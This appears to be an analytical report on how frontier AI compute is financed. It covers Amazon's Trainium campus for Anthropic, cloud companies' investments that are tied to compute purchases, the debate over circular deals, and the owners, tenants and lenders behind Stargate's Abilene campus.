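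Anthropic got capacity that it couldn't have paid for on its own. It raised about $13 billion from investors in September 2025, when the seven buildings at New Carlisle had already cost an estimated $15.1 billion. Amazon paid for the buildings and chips, and it bears the loss if the chips become obsolete sooner than expected. Anthropic pays rent, and Amazon announced in April 2026 that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. According to Anthropic, the deal covers Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips, with an option on later generations.

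### Who is more tied to whom

When a campus uses Nvidia chips, as Fairwater does, the developer can run much the same software at another cloud company, and the owner can rent the machines to almost anyone. Trainium chips make it harder for the developer to move and for the owner to find another customer.

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free software library that works with many kinds of chip. A compiler then translates the code into instructions for a particular chip. Amazon has released a tool that lets developers run PyTorch code on its Trainium chips without rewriting it, according to Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026).

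However, automatic translation rarely gets the most out of a chip, so large developers write the most heavily used operations by hand. Amazon has a second tool for this, which lets them decide where each piece of data sits in the chip's memory and when it moves. A developer that leaves Trainium has to redo this work for the new chip. It may also have to divide its models across chips differently, because Amazon links Trainium2 chips in groups of 64 and other suppliers use other arrangements. Then it has to check that the models still behave as before.

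Anthropic has already done much of this work, since it also runs its models on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. It has arranged at least $286 billion of TPU capacity and is developing its own chip, according to a Bloomberg report that Voltgrid News relayed. Finding another gigawatt would be harder than moving the software. New Carlisle's current capacity equals about 70 per cent of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and other cloud companies are short of capacity too. Anthropic's dependence on Amazon therefore seems to come more from the general shortage of compute than from Trainium itself.

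In 2025 Amazon probably depended on Anthropic more than the reverse. Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2, and Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to use much more than Amazon did for its own products. Had Anthropic left, Amazon could have reused the buildings, which have the same air-cooled design as its ordinary data centres, but it would have had hundreds of thousands of chips that few other companies had software for. Few companies could also fill a site as big as New Carlisle, which now has more computing capacity than SpaceXAI used in total at the end of 2025.

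Amazon now has more options. OpenAI has become one of the few large Trainium customers, and Amazon has also won over companies such as Uber and Pinterest. The chips have also improved. Ontiveros and colleagues called Trainium2 "largely unproven" in 2025, but *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300.

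*Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said in July 2026 that AWS wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand that year, and probably not in 2027 either. He has an interest in talking up demand, and he was speaking about AWS as a whole. New Carlisle mostly holds the older Trainium2, and Amazon still offers discounts and incentives to get customers to use its chips. Amazon could probably find new users for the campus if Anthropic left, but moving many smaller customers onto Trainium would take time, and the chips would lose value in the meantime.

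Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems for use in other companies' data centres from late 2027. Anthropic might then be able to leave Amazon's cloud and run its Trainium software in buildings it leases itself. But Trainium supply depends on how much the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC can produce, and Amazon is already struggling to secure enough capacity for the next generation. Anthropic, whose engineers helped design the chips, would be competing with outside buyers for them.

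## Investment in exchange for compute purchases

Amazon rents the machines at New Carlisle to Anthropic and is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Microsoft both invests in OpenAI and supplies it with compute, and Google does the same for Anthropic. These suppliers usually tie their investments to compute contracts, so some of the money they put into a developer comes back to them as revenue.

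### Five billion dollars, out and back

In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, on top of the $8 billion it had invested since 2023. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of capacity. Amazon presented the investment as separate from the spending, but the later $20 billion depends on "certain commercial milestones".

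Amazon pays Anthropic the first $5 billion and receives shares. This doesn't count as an expense, because Amazon has only swapped one asset for another. Anthropic then spends the money on AWS, and Amazon books $5 billion of revenue. If, for example, the computing costs Amazon $3.5 billion in power, staff and wear on the chips, Amazon has spent that amount, got its $5 billion back, and owns shares that Anthropic sold for $5 billion. In effect it has traded computing for shares, but its accounts would show an ordinary sale with a profit of $1.5 billion.

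Amazon's investment would cover only a minority of the spending Anthropic has promised, even if Anthropic spent all of the money at Amazon. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found in Anthropic's prospectus that the minimum commitment is $110.0 billion through April 2036. The new investment of up to $25 billion is 23 per cent of that, or 30 per cent with the earlier $8 billion.

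The investment matters more in the early years. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, so $25 billion would cover it for two years and three months if it all arrived in time. Amazon had paid $10 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon pays the other $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as the capacity it supplies to Anthropic reaches agreed levels, so the money should arrive at about the same time as the bills for that capacity.

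Building the data centres would cost Amazon more than the shares. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $190 billion. Amazon's use of its own chips probably reduces that cost, but $110 billion of rent still looks too low to pay for that much capacity. Either Anthropic will spend well above the minimum or it won't take the full 5 GW.

### What the shares are worth and what they control

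Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend at Amazon over ten years. If Amazon kept a third of that minimum as profit, it would earn about $37 billion. Its paper gain on the stake is therefore already far larger than its likely profit from supplying Anthropic.

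The gain is uncertain because Amazon hasn't sold the shares. More than half of the stake is convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day. If Anthropic's business collapsed, Amazon would lose both a very large customer and most of the value of its stake.

The stake gives Amazon little say in how Anthropic is run. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and their agreements limit Amazon to 12 per cent of the company and Google to 14.99 per cent, although each investor can waive its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can generally choose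 a majority of the board.

Amazon has more leverage through its commercial terms. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that could not be converted into shares without taking Amazon over the 12 per cent limit. Zinner explains that when the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic. It probably owes Anthropic a lot, because it sells Claude to its own cloud customers and passes on the proceeds. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The right to deduct would be most valuable if Anthropic ran short of cash, because Amazon could recover the debt without waiting for Anthropic to pay.

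### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft got much stronger rights for much less money. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft relaxes data centre grip on OpenAI amid US$500b joint venture* reports that from 2019 Microsoft had the exclusive right to build new computing infrastructure for OpenAI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to get a new cluster from Oracle or Google.

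The original partnership also entitled Microsoft to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*. A revenue share doesn't depend on where the models run, so if OpenAI serves a ChatGPT subscriber from Oracle's machines, Oracle gets the rent and Microsoft still gets its percentage. Twenty per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would be about $2.6 billion.

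The exclusive right to build ended in January 2025, the day OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate. Microsoft (2025) replaced it with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer new business to Microsoft before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft also approved additional capacity "primarily for research and training of models". It kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI could therefore train models on other companies' machines, but businesses building on those models still had to use Azure.

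Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. After the restructuring Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft gave up first refusal, which had let it hold up OpenAI's deals with other suppliers, and in exchange OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

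The API would stay exclusive to Azure until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. If OpenAI declared that it had AGI, an independent panel would have to confirm this before the exclusivity ended. Exceptions included US national security customers, who could use the API on any cloud. Microsoft in turn became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

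In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of what remained of the exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The companies capped the total revenue share OpenAI would pay Microsoft but kept the percentage the same, although OpenAI had earlier told some shareholders that it would fall considerably. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI reports had been 20 per cent.

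| Right | Before 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To supply new capacity | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal | Any supplier | Any supplier |
| To host the API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, with exceptions | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| To use OpenAI's models in its own products | Microsoft, exclusively | Microsoft, exclusively | Microsoft, exclusively until AGI | Microsoft, without exclusivity |
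| To a share of revenue | Both companies | Both companies | Both companies, until a panel confirms AGI | Microsoft only, through 2030 and up to a cap |

Microsoft gave up its rights to exclude other suppliers, but OpenAI's payments to it kept growing. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the next quarter, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue. At $10 billion a quarter, an order of $250 billion would take more than six years to fulfil.

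Exclusivity had probably become less useful to Microsoft, because OpenAI wanted more capacity than any one company could build. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that attributes about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Keeping OpenAI short of compute would have harmed Microsoft's own sales and the value of its shares. None of the renegotiations changed who owns the machines in Azure, which Microsoft still runs.

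### Other versions of the exchange

Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, including $10 billion immediately, according to Fortune (2026). It bought the first $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but Zinner finds up to $20 billion of further financing in the prospectus. Google may defer the money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past.

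According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft fills its AI data centres largely with Nvidia chips, so part of Nvidia's investment can return to it indirectly, when Anthropic pays Microsoft and Microsoft orders chips.

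In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, including $15 billion immediately. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI.

| Investors and developer | Planned investment | Committed purchases from the cloud company | Investment as a share of purchases |
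|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | $25 billion | $110 billion | 23% |
| Google in Anthropic | $30–40 billion | $121 billion | 25–33% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic | $15 billion | $45 billion | 33% |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum for Google. Microsoft's minimum also comes from Anthropic's filing and is 50% higher than the $30 billion first announced. In most of these deals, the investment would cover between a quarter and a third of the purchases, and the developer has to raise the rest elsewhere. None of the three cloud companies got the exclusivity Microsoft once had with OpenAI. In April 2026, Anthropic was advertising Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds (Anthropic, 2026).

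AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, used its own shares instead of cash. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can buy the shares in stages, as it takes delivery of up to 6 GW of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The warrants work like a rebate that grows with each order. AMD's other shareholders pay for it by ending up with a smaller part of the company.

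Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent for its chips. Rijo found an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of quarterly payments on leased equipment. Anthropic can't take any of the loan as cash. The interest is normally 9 per cent a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom waits to be paid and bears the risk of default, rather than giving Anthropic cash that returns to it as rent.

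The best-known plan of this kind never took effect as announced. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Nvidia was to pay in stages as OpenAI built 10 GW of data centres, or $10 billion per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's prices, that is almost 40 per cent of the cost of a gigawatt's servers and network.

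A letter of intent isn't binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in an ordinary funding round. The press reported in July that the two companies were discussing $600 billion of financing, but in August they signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion, as Francis notes in *Is there an AI bubble?*. The guarantee supports a data centre in Ohio where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier, according to Lee's *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (2026). Nvidia's exclusive right covers only that site, whereas Microsoft's covered all of OpenAI's new capacity.

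### The charge that the deals are circular

Critics say such deals make demand for AI computing look larger than it is, because a supplier's sales rise partly from funding its own customer. Higher sales raise the supplier's share price and make borrowing easier, which pays for more data centres and more investments. The developer's valuation also rises, and the supplier can report the gain on its stake as profit. If the developer's customers then spend less than expected, sales, share values and lending fall together.

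There is a precedent in the telecoms bubble that burst around 2000. Equipment makers lent phone companies money to buy equipment, and when the phone companies failed, the makers lost both the loans and the orders.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, tried to measure how common these arrangements are. According to Lee, it examined 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies and found that 55.2 per cent of the investment in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Where one AI company invested in another, one also supplied the other in 16.1 per cent of cases, but those cases made up 46.4 per cent of the money. Large investments are therefore much more likely than small ones to go to a customer or supplier. If the 55.2 per cent is also a share of the money, about a quarter of all investment in AI companies came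 from a company that also did business with the recipient.

The BIS figures show how much investment and trade overlap, but not whether the customers would have bought less without the investment. A chip maker knows early which of its customers are growing, so it might invest in them because it expects a good return, as any other investor would.

Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, accepts that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer. But he objects that a substantial part of the money Anthropic uses to buy computing from Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, either directly through their investments or indirectly, because having two such large backers made other investors more willing to invest in Anthropic.

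Baker is more worried about Nvidia. Its stakes in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, although part of the increase may reflect higher share prices. He expects demand for its chips to drop sharply now that Jensen Huang, its long-serving chief executive, has left, because a successor may be less willing to finance customers. *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) also singles out Nvidia's financing of its customers as a weak point. The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in September 2026 that the circular structure of AI finance could increase losses.

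### Whether outside customers now pay

Developers reply that they buy compute because their customers want it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on its models, twice as many as two months earlier. That shows broad demand but is a poor measure of total demand, since 1,000 customers at $1 million each would bring in only $1 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue was then running at $30 billion a year. A more useful test is to compare revenue from outside customers with the compute bill.

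OpenAI failed this test in 2025. About 9 per cent of its revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which leaves about $11.9 billion from other customers. That covered at most 73 per cent of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing, and investors had to fund the rest and all other costs, including salaries. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI received from all its customers.

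Anthropic would have failed too, since it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, those costs had fallen to 55 per cent of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $17 billion and spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or a little under 60 per cent. The improvement seems to have stalled, but revenue from customers now covers the whole compute bill, with several billion dollars left over.

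Only part of that $17 billion is outside money that Anthropic can keep. When a cloud company sells Claude to its own customers, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and then gives the cloud company a share. Epoch AI estimated this share at 20 to 40 per cent of such sales in 2025. If the same terms still apply and cloud marketplaces still account for 48 per cent of revenue, the cloud companies keep between $1.6 billion and $3.3 billion a quarter, leaving Anthropic with at least $13.7 billion.

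Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Claude, and the money they spend on it could be returning to them as payment for compute. But Anthropic's revenue from other customers would still cover its compute bill unless these three companies accounted for more than a fifth of its total revenue. That would be more than twice the share that OpenAI got from its two investors in 2025. It also seems unlikely because so many other businesses use Claude, though some of them are start-ups that themselves depend on investors' money.

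Anthropic's bank balance is further evidence against Baker's direct argument. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Amazon and Google have together invested at least $28 billion, so most of their money can't have come back to them as rent yet. The indirect argument is harder to test, since nobody knows how much Anthropic could have raised without the two companies.

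The balance could change as larger payments come due. Francis counts $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's filing, about half of it due before the end of 2030. That half comes to more than $100 billion a year, while revenue is currently running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, so it may well grow enough to cover the payments. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic would have to draw on its savings or its investors again.

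It is harder to say whether OpenAI now passes the test, because it hasn't filed public accounts. It has signed more compute contracts than Anthropic and still relies on investors for large sums. Lee traces a $10 billion payment that SoftBank sent OpenAI on 1 October 2026, using money from bonds it had sold in September. OpenAI pays data centre rent to an energy company in SoftBank's group and buys chips from Nvidia, which owns shares in OpenAI. Nobody can show that the same dollars passed through all of these transactions, but the charge of circularity fits OpenAI better than it fits Anthropic.

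How much a supplier has at stake depends on its size. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's annual commitments to its suppliers equal 1.5 per cent of total revenue for Amazon, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft and 4.1 per cent for Google's parent, Alphabet, but 39 per cent for Broadcom and 63 per cent for SpaceX. Losing Anthropic's business would barely reduce Amazon's total sales, but SpaceX would have far more trouble replacing the revenue. A fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt Amazon much more than the lost sales, because Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about a third of Amazon's annual revenue.

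## The chain of owners and tenants at Stargate's Abilene campus

At Abilene, Texas, the land, the buildings and the chips each have a different owner, and OpenAI, which uses the machines, owns none of them. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns all three. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the Abilene campus has 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power, and its capital cost is $31.2 billion.

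| Party | Pays | Receives | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Unpublished | Unpublished | The land |
| Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | About $5 billion in cash, plus loan repayments | Oracle's rent | The buildings |
| JPMorgan and any other lenders | About $9.6 billion | Interest and repayment | Probably a claim on the buildings and the rent |
| Oracle | Rent, and the cost of the chips | OpenAI's payments for computing | The buildings for 15 years, and the chips outright |
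| OpenAI | Oracle's bills | Computing | The use of the machines |

### The land, the buildings and the loans

The campus stands on a site called the Lancium Clean Campus. Its developers first planned to mine cryptocurrency there, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). The site has had a 200 MW substation since 2022, which could power the first two data centre buildings after an upgrade. The companies' announcements do not give the terms on which the buildings occupy Lancium's land, so it is unclear what Lancium could do in a dispute.

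The buildings belong to a joint venture between Crusoe, a data centre developer, Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that manages hundreds of billions of dollars, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a smaller investor that specialises in data centres. Crusoe (2024) described the first phase, two buildings for $3.4 billion, as a "forward takeout", which means that investors commit before construction to take over the finished building. The developer then knows it will get its money back and can start on the next project. In May 2025, Crusoe announced six more buildings, which brought the venture to $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025).

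Most of that money is borrowed. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes a Financial Times report that JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in two loans, while Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash. Debt therefore paid for almost two-thirds of the project. Construction lenders normally take the buildings and the rent as security.

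The lenders could count on the rent because the venture had already found a strong tenant. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) mentions a single "Fortune 100" company with a long-term lease on the whole campus. That company is Oracle, which agreed to a 15-year lease. TechSpot wrongly attributed the lease to OpenAI. Oracle's rent isn't public, but it would have to average $1 billion a year to return the $15 billion over the lease, before any interest or profit.

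A person involved in other Stargate projects told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because Microsoft was "more creditworthy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. The same concern helps explain why Oracle is in the chain, since it puts its own credit behind OpenAI, which landlords and banks trust less.

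### Oracle's chips and OpenAI's use of them

Oracle fills the buildings with chips it buys itself. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That number fits Epoch AI's estimate, since eight buildings with about 50,000 chips each would provide roughly a million H100-equivalents.

The price is harder to believe, because it works out at $100,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's usual prices imply about $53,000, including the chip's share of the servers and network. A GB200 "superchip" combines two graphics chips, so the newspaper's sources may have multiplied the price of a pair by the number of single chips. Epoch AI's usual price for land and buildings is about $10 billion, which is also lower than the venture's budget of $15 billion. That may be because the budget includes the cost of the loans and a gas power plant, which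 Oracle has described as a backup to the grid.

Some accounts name Crusoe as the campus's operator and others name Oracle. Both are probably right, with Crusoe running the buildings' power and cooling and Oracle running the computers as part of its cloud. OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing and has used it to train a model that Oracle calls Astra-6.

The full 1.02 million H100-equivalents may not be running yet. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, which Epoch AI converts to 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that the last two started up around 1 November, because an earlier building took seven months to start up from a similar stage of construction. But on 20 November Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete".

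Siegler recounts that xAI planned to use the site before OpenAI did, but walked away in 2024 because Elon Musk thought he could build a data centre faster himself. Microsoft then turned down a deal to rent the machines from Oracle and pass them on to OpenAI. Oracle stayed in the chain while its prospective customers changed. The campus is dedicated to OpenAI by contract, and the same buildings could have served xAI, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

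### The $500 billion company that doesn't own Abilene

Stargate does not own the Abilene campus, though many people understandably believe it does. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced Stargate as "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and was already building in Texas. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, would also put in money. Even Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on Abilene, called Stargate a "federal government initiative", although the announcement listed no US government funding.

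Construction at Abilene had begun in June 2024, seven months before the Stargate announcement, and Crusoe's partners had already found funding and a tenant for the first two buildings. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Stargate "has not invested in the site".

The $500 billion was a target, and the founders planned to contribute only a small part of it. Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion. TechSpot reported another $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX. These contributions total $52 billion, about a tenth of the target and half of the $100 billion that OpenAI and SoftBank said they would begin deploying "immediately". Lenders and other investors would have had to supply the rest.

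Very little of the planned company was ever formed. The Financial Times described Stargate as incorporated in early 2025, but Stocktwits reported that Oracle's then chief executive, Safra Catz, said in mid-2025 that it hadn't formed yet. Both could be true if the partners had registered a company without agreeing on how to fund and run it. By February 2026 the joint venture still had no staff and wasn't developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. The partners couldn't agree on who was responsible for what. OpenAI tried to build data centres by itself but couldn't get the financing, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

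In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture. OpenAI described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Stargate is now best understood as a brand name for OpenAI's contracts with many landlords and cloud companies. Fortune (2025) put Stargate's pipeline at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, but these figures are totals of planned capacity and spending across many sites, and no single company holds that money.

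The sites also have different owners. Crusoe's venture owns the buildings at Abilene, and Oracle leases them. Tom's Hardware relays that SoftBank agreed to own "the Texas data center" and lease it to OpenAI, so that must be another site in Texas. The report has probably added to the confusion.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced that they might add 600 MW next to the eight buildings. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on 6 March 2026 that they had dropped the plan after prolonged negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. They had never finalised a lease for the expansion, so neither was bound to go ahead.

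OpenAI declined the expansion several weeks before the news broke, according to The Information. Oracle still planned to go ahead for a different AI customer, but then changed its mind too. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, publicly confirmed that OpenAI had considered expanding Abilene but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Babu and Singh (2026), in *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*, cite a source who said that another campus already under construction would supply the 600 MW.

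OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle* quotes CNBC, whose source said OpenAI wanted newer Nvidia chips. The Information reported that the expansion wouldn't have power for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* concludes that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware.

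Oracle could have put Vera Rubin chips in the new buildings too, which weakens that argument. The wait for power seems more important. The first building on the expansion site should now get power in mid-2027. In November 2026, Oracle expected to hand over Vera Rubin racks within weeks at Shackelford, its next large campus for OpenAI. By going elsewhere, OpenAI probably gets the newer chips at least half a year sooner.

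Reliability problems may also have contributed. According to Bloomberg's sources, winter weather damaged cooling equipment and shut down several buildings for days, straining relations between Oracle and Crusoe. Only two buildings were in service at the time, so the outage may have stopped most of the working machines. Both companies told Bloomberg that their relationship was good (Suresh, 2026, *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site*).

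Oracle disputed the coverage twice. On 9 March it called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", and added that it had finished leasing another 4.5 GW for OpenAI. *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also reports the reply of Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, who repeated that the companies were not going ahead with the expansion lease but agreed that the 4.5 GW was on track. The next day Oracle wrote that the campus "remains on schedule" and that any claim of a delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate.

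Neither statement mentioned the expansion lease, and Katti's comment and Microsoft's later deal both support Bloomberg on that point. Oracle's claim about the schedule is also doubtful, because in May 2025 Crusoe expected to have power in the last six buildings by mid-2026, but by March 2026 it expected to complete them by the end of the year. Oracle may have been using later dates from its own contracts. It also had reason to choose its words carefully, because shareholders were suing it over what it had disclosed about the construction programme.

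Crusoe now needed another tenant. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the site and approached Meta about a lease, because Nvidia wanted to keep AMD's chips out. Meta didn't take the lease. On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build two buildings there for Microsoft, each with 336 MW of IT power, and a 900 MW power plant. Bloomberg had put the lease at roughly 700 MW, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. That article describes the data centre as already built, but Crusoe was still clearing the land.

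OpenAI could refuse the expansion at no known cost, but there is no sign that it could choose which company leased the adjacent site instead. Crusoe could choose the tenant, and Nvidia could try to influence the choice by paying a deposit. Crusoe also carried most of the risk, since it had a large site to develop and no tenant. It found one within three weeks of Bloomberg's report. Oracle gave up possible revenue, and its shares fell 1.1 per cent on the day of the report. It is unclear whether Nvidia got its deposit back.

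The losses were small because demand for computing was strong and nobody had signed a lease. In the eight original buildings, Oracle owes rent for 15 years and owns the chips, so it would be the first to lose money if OpenAI stopped paying.

### Oracle between OpenAI and its lenders

Besides Abilene, Oracle has a cloud contract with OpenAI worth a reported $300 billion. Briefly's *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule* puts the contract at roughly 4.5 GW of capacity, which Oracle is leasing at other sites, including ones in Michigan and Wisconsin. Oracle doesn't normally build or own the data centres it uses, so its ability to deliver on time depends partly on its landlords.

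Reports usually give the length of the $300 billion contract as five years, which would mean an average of $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Briefly also mentions a contribution of $30 billion a year to Oracle's revenue from 2027. At that rate, the full amount would take ten years to pay, so either the payments rise steeply or the contract runs longer than five years.

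Oracle has to buy the chips before OpenAI pays for using them. At Epoch AI's average of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and network equipment for 4.5 GW of IT power would cost $117 billion. If the 4.5 GW is facility power instead, and the same share reaches IT equipment as at Abilene (824 MW of 1.2 GW), the cost would be about $80 billion. Even at the higher cost, $183 billion of the contract would remain for rent, electricity, staff, interest and profit.

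Oracle could therefore make a large profit if OpenAI pays in full. But if its other leases last as long as the one at Abilene, it will owe rent for about ten years after a five-year contract with OpenAI ends. It would then also need a customer for old chips, or the money to replace them.

Investors have worried about this for most of the past year. Particle's *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On* reports that Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt, that its share price had roughly halved, and that the rating agency S&P had warned it might downgrade the company. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in the financial year that ended in May 2026, $5.7 billion more than it had forecast, and planned to raise another $40 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*).

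Oracle presented a financing plan to investors on 28 October (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). In November it raised $20 billion, about half from new shares and half from debt (Faisal, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*, 2026).

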